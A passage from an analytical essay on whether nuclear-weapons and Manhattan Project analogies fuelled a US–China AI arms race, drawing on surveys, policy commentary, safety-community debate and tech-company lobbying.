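But the experiment has several limits. Everyone, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was under way, so the researchers could not measure the effect of hearing about a race. The articles warned about war between countries, whereas the 2023 extinction statement was about AI itself. The researchers did not test the article about staying ahead of China without its nuclear comparison, so the effect of the comparison itself is unknown. The Musk and Hawking articles gave a similar warning with different results, so some of the effect may have come from the person quoted. Participants also read only one short text and answered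 immediately, four years before ChatGPT came out.

The study also didn't sample officials, which matters because the commission needed only twelve members to agree on a Manhattan Project. People who work on national security think about rivals every day, so when they hear that a technology is dangerous, they may be quicker than the public to see it as a weapon a rival could get. Or they may be harder to influence, because they have heard many such claims.

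A better experiment would vary the danger and the rival separately. Researchers could tell one group that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, tell another only that it is extremely dangerous, and mention China to half of each group. A third group could read the words "Manhattan Project". If the nuclear wording raised support for a crash program only among people who had also read about China, the comparison would be making an existing rivalry worse rather than creating one. If support rose only in the Manhattan Project group, warnings about danger would not be the cause.

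### What the public thought about AGI and China

Zhang and Dafoe asked about support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. They did not ask whether the government should race to build AGI. Of the respondents, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. More people expected it to be harmful than beneficial, and 12% thought it would be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. The typical respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

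These answers do not suggest much public enthusiasm for a race. But about 49% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, almost the same as for university researchers and more than for the federal government as a whole. The public might therefore have accepted a crash program run by the Pentagon more readily than one run by a civilian department.

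Americans also rated Chinese AI research more highly than their own. Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents to rate American AI research and others to rate China's. About 46% called American research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% for Chinese research, even though the United States was ahead by most measures at the time. The Center for the Governance of AI suggests that news stories about China catching up may have caused this, and warns that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions.

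All of this is eight years old. Since then, people have used AI systems and heard the heads of AI companies warn about extinction, so the public could now be more afraid either of AGI itself or of China having it.

### Why the comparison might encourage a race

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. She thinks the comparison to nuclear weapons has become the dominant one and is now everywhere in government speeches, policy debates and the news. If she is right, even a small effect on each person who hears it could matter.

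*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests how the comparison might make people want to race. It responds to the extinction statement and argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack risks repeating the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race. People who expect AI's arrival to be one enormous event can easily conclude that all that matters is who controls it when it arrives.

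The essay recommends comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, including in the country that attacked first. The damage would spread through many systems at once and be hard to predict. The essay likens this to AI that spreads disinformation, polarizes politics and weakens trust. Racing towards that kind of harm would be strange, since nobody could confine it to one country.

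The essay still makes a nuclear comparison. It objects to one picture of nuclear danger, but offers no evidence about how people respond to either picture. All-or-nothing thinking also doesn't always lead to a race. As The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls, the American magazine editor Freda Kirchwey published an editorial called "One World or None" days after Hiroshima. She argued that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body with real power controlled the bomb. A collection of essays with the same title, by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946. These writers saw the choice in all-or-nothing terms, and they wanted something close to world government.

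Tooze worries that historical comparisons comfort people more than they frighten them. Someone who feels uncertain about AI looks for a precedent and finds a story whose ending is already known. In the nuclear case, countries managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. He thinks this ending is more consoling because people rarely state it. If he is right, the nuclear comparison could encourage a race by making it look survivable. The comparison is also subject to survivorship bias, since a nuclear war in 1962 would have killed many of the people who could have told the story differently.

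American officials use the Manhattan Project as a story about winning. The Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, posted on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, which quotes the post, says the Trump administration is committing itself fully to AI and borrowing its metaphors from the nuclear arms race. But the department already wanted to lead in AI, so it may only be using the comparison to advertise a decision it has made.

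The phrase has also failed to persuade at least one official. In 2017, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials that the Chinese already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI, according to a New Yorker story cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is only one person's recollection, but accounts of how government officials reacted to the comparison are rare.

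### Did AI safety advocates contribute?

When the commission published its recommendation in November 2024, some people in the AI safety movement feared they were partly responsible. In an online discussion that week, one person said they had spent the whole day crying. They thought the movement had been careless, and that Aschenbrenner would probably not have written *Situational Awareness* without its ideas and the mentors he found there.

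Others disagreed, asking whether anybody had made him write the chapter on beating China and doubting that his mentors had hoped for an arms race. They also compared the movement to the physicists of the 1930s, who were necessary for building the bomb but might not have prevented it by behaving better.

Some of them thought the movement had done more harm by supporting limits on chip exports to China. One argued that such limits were a declaration of hostility and were hard to justify without believing that a race would come eventually.

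Some evidence supports that view. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022. Several of the people involved had worked at research organizations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI safety and also funds Transformer. After ChatGPT appeared, the idea spread among officials that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first.

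Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes a similar change in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. In 2021 and 2022, American policymakers looked for ways to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. They gradually came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might gain unspecified advantages by reaching AGI first.

If these accounts are right, the advocates who felt guilty had some reason to. But they influenced people mainly through forecasts about AGI and beliefs about what it would do for its owner. An official could accept all of these without thinking about the bomb. Signing a statement that compares AI to nuclear war also doesn't require accepting any of them. The belief that the winner would dominate permanently seems the most likely to start a race, since someone who thought AGI was close and would arrive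 suddenly might just as easily want to stop its development.

### Nuclear comparisons used against racing

Many writers have used the same history to argue for restraint. In 2022, before any of the calls for an AGI Manhattan Project, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a warning about mistaken arms-race fears, including the fear of a German bomb. An opinion piece against a second Manhattan Project in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, uses the same example and calls it an illusion that safety comes from outpacing rivals.

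Gibbons also reaches a cautious conclusion. The American armed forces try to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control at all times, and she argues that AI models should meet the same standard if they are as dangerous as some experts claim. She says protecting the public may mean delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI systems that improve themselves. She also warns against leaving huge decisions to one person, citing the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and quotes one of Altman's former colleagues, who said Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button".

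The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, takes his comparisons from the Cold War rather than from 1945. In 1953 Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth thinks this comparison may be too optimistic for AI, because the superpowers eventually reached a stable standoff and AI is changing too fast for that. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, and Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies, each holding matches, in a room full of gasoline.

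Choosing Chicken over the prisoner's dilemma makes a practical difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other car won't swerve should swerve, because losing is better than a crash. So two metaphors from the same period of nuclear history give opposite advice to a government that believes China will never stop. (Each driver also has a reason to look as if he will never swerve, which is how people end up crashing.)

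Reactions to the original bomb also changed over time. In the autumn of 1945, The New York Times and The Washington Post ran many editorials in favor of international control. By 1947 the Times was publishing articles in favor of American nuclear superiority, and in 1950 the Post supported building the hydrogen bomb. The bomb was terrifying throughout this period. The biggest change was in how Americans saw the Soviet Union, which suggests that fear of a weapon leads to a race mainly when people already fear a particular rival.

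A person can also take the history as a forecast. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons scientists built something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons eerily similar to those of AI developers today, and concluded that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is possible. This forecast rests on a single case, in which the scientists did go ahead. Tallarita does not recommend a race, and he hopes that understanding the physicists might help people think again, but a reader who accepts his forecast may see little point in holding back.

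### Race talk without the bomb

Many people who don't use the nuclear comparison are just as keen to race as those who do, which suggests that the comparison isn't the main cause of the race.

In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also mentioned nuclear technology, but as an example of something Russia shared with other countries. China had published its national AI plan a few weeks earlier. American defense circles noticed at once, and a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank described a contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer.

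The space race is a natural comparison for people who want to win. It had a clear finish line, the Moon, which the United States reached first, and the Soviet Union lost little except prestige. People can also accept the comparison without believing that AI is dangerous. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

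The Sputnik comparison is still somewhat tied to nuclear weapons, though. Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957 partly because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead, and a false alarm about a missile gap followed. A person who talks about Sputnik may be drawing on some of that fear without mentioning it.

President Trump's best-known remark on the subject contains no historical comparison. On September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "Whoever wins AI wins". This account is from Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a fiercely critical opinion piece, but Rendall and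 colleagues quote the same slogan in capital letters.

The slogan leaves unclear what the prize is and how anyone would know who had won it. It fits equally well whether AI is a weapon, an industry or a source of national pride. But Trump's order of November 2025 had compared an AI program to the Manhattan Project, so he had encountered the comparison. Its absence from one remark can't show that it had no influence on him.

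### What the technology companies did

A simpler explanation for much of the race talk is that companies found it useful. A 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to get policies they wanted. One of its co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which sets out much of the evidence.

While testifying to the Senate in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI told the government that it needed to spend more on military AI to counter China, and both won large defense contracts in the same period. In 2024 a website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on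 AI". In its advice to the Trump administration on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the US-China arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it earns them government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use national-security language to get rid of rules, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Three months before the commission's report, Werner (2024) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that the leading AI companies had once talked mostly about benefiting all of humanity. Within two years, they and their investors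 were describing a contest that one country would lose. She warned that this language would win them government support but also give China a reason to join the race.

This evidence shows that companies talked about a race when it suited them, but they may have believed what they said. Transformer accepts that some of them are probably sincere. The evidence also doesn't show how much they changed officials' minds. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, and ChatGPT was released halfway through that period.

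The companies' version of the race is also quite different from a Manhattan Project. Cruz wanted the government to leave AI developers alone. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said winning meant the world would run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The Biden administration had restricted chip sales because of the same rivalry. So people can believe in a race without supporting a crash program, and most of the companies that promoted the race would probably have disliked one, since it could have put the government in charge of them.

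So the nuclear comparison was not necessary for race talk, and companies had strong reasons to promote a race without it. It may have had more influence on the kind of program the commission recommended. A space race or a trade rivalry suggests subsidies, contracts and perhaps a new agency, whereas "Manhattan Project" suggests a single urgent program to build a decisive invention. The commission probably would not have asked Congress to fund "racing to and acquiring" AGI if it had thought of AGI as a new kind of electricity.

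Chinese officials have used that comparison. China's main economic planning body, writing in a state newspaper, likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer takes this as a sign that Beijing sees AI as a tool for the whole economy rather than a decisive weapon. But the strategy may have led to the comparison, rather than the other way around. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, but many factories that could use AI, so it suits them to think that countries benefit from AI by using it widely. American companies that need investors to pay for enormous data centers have a similar reason to prefer describing AI as a race with a winner.
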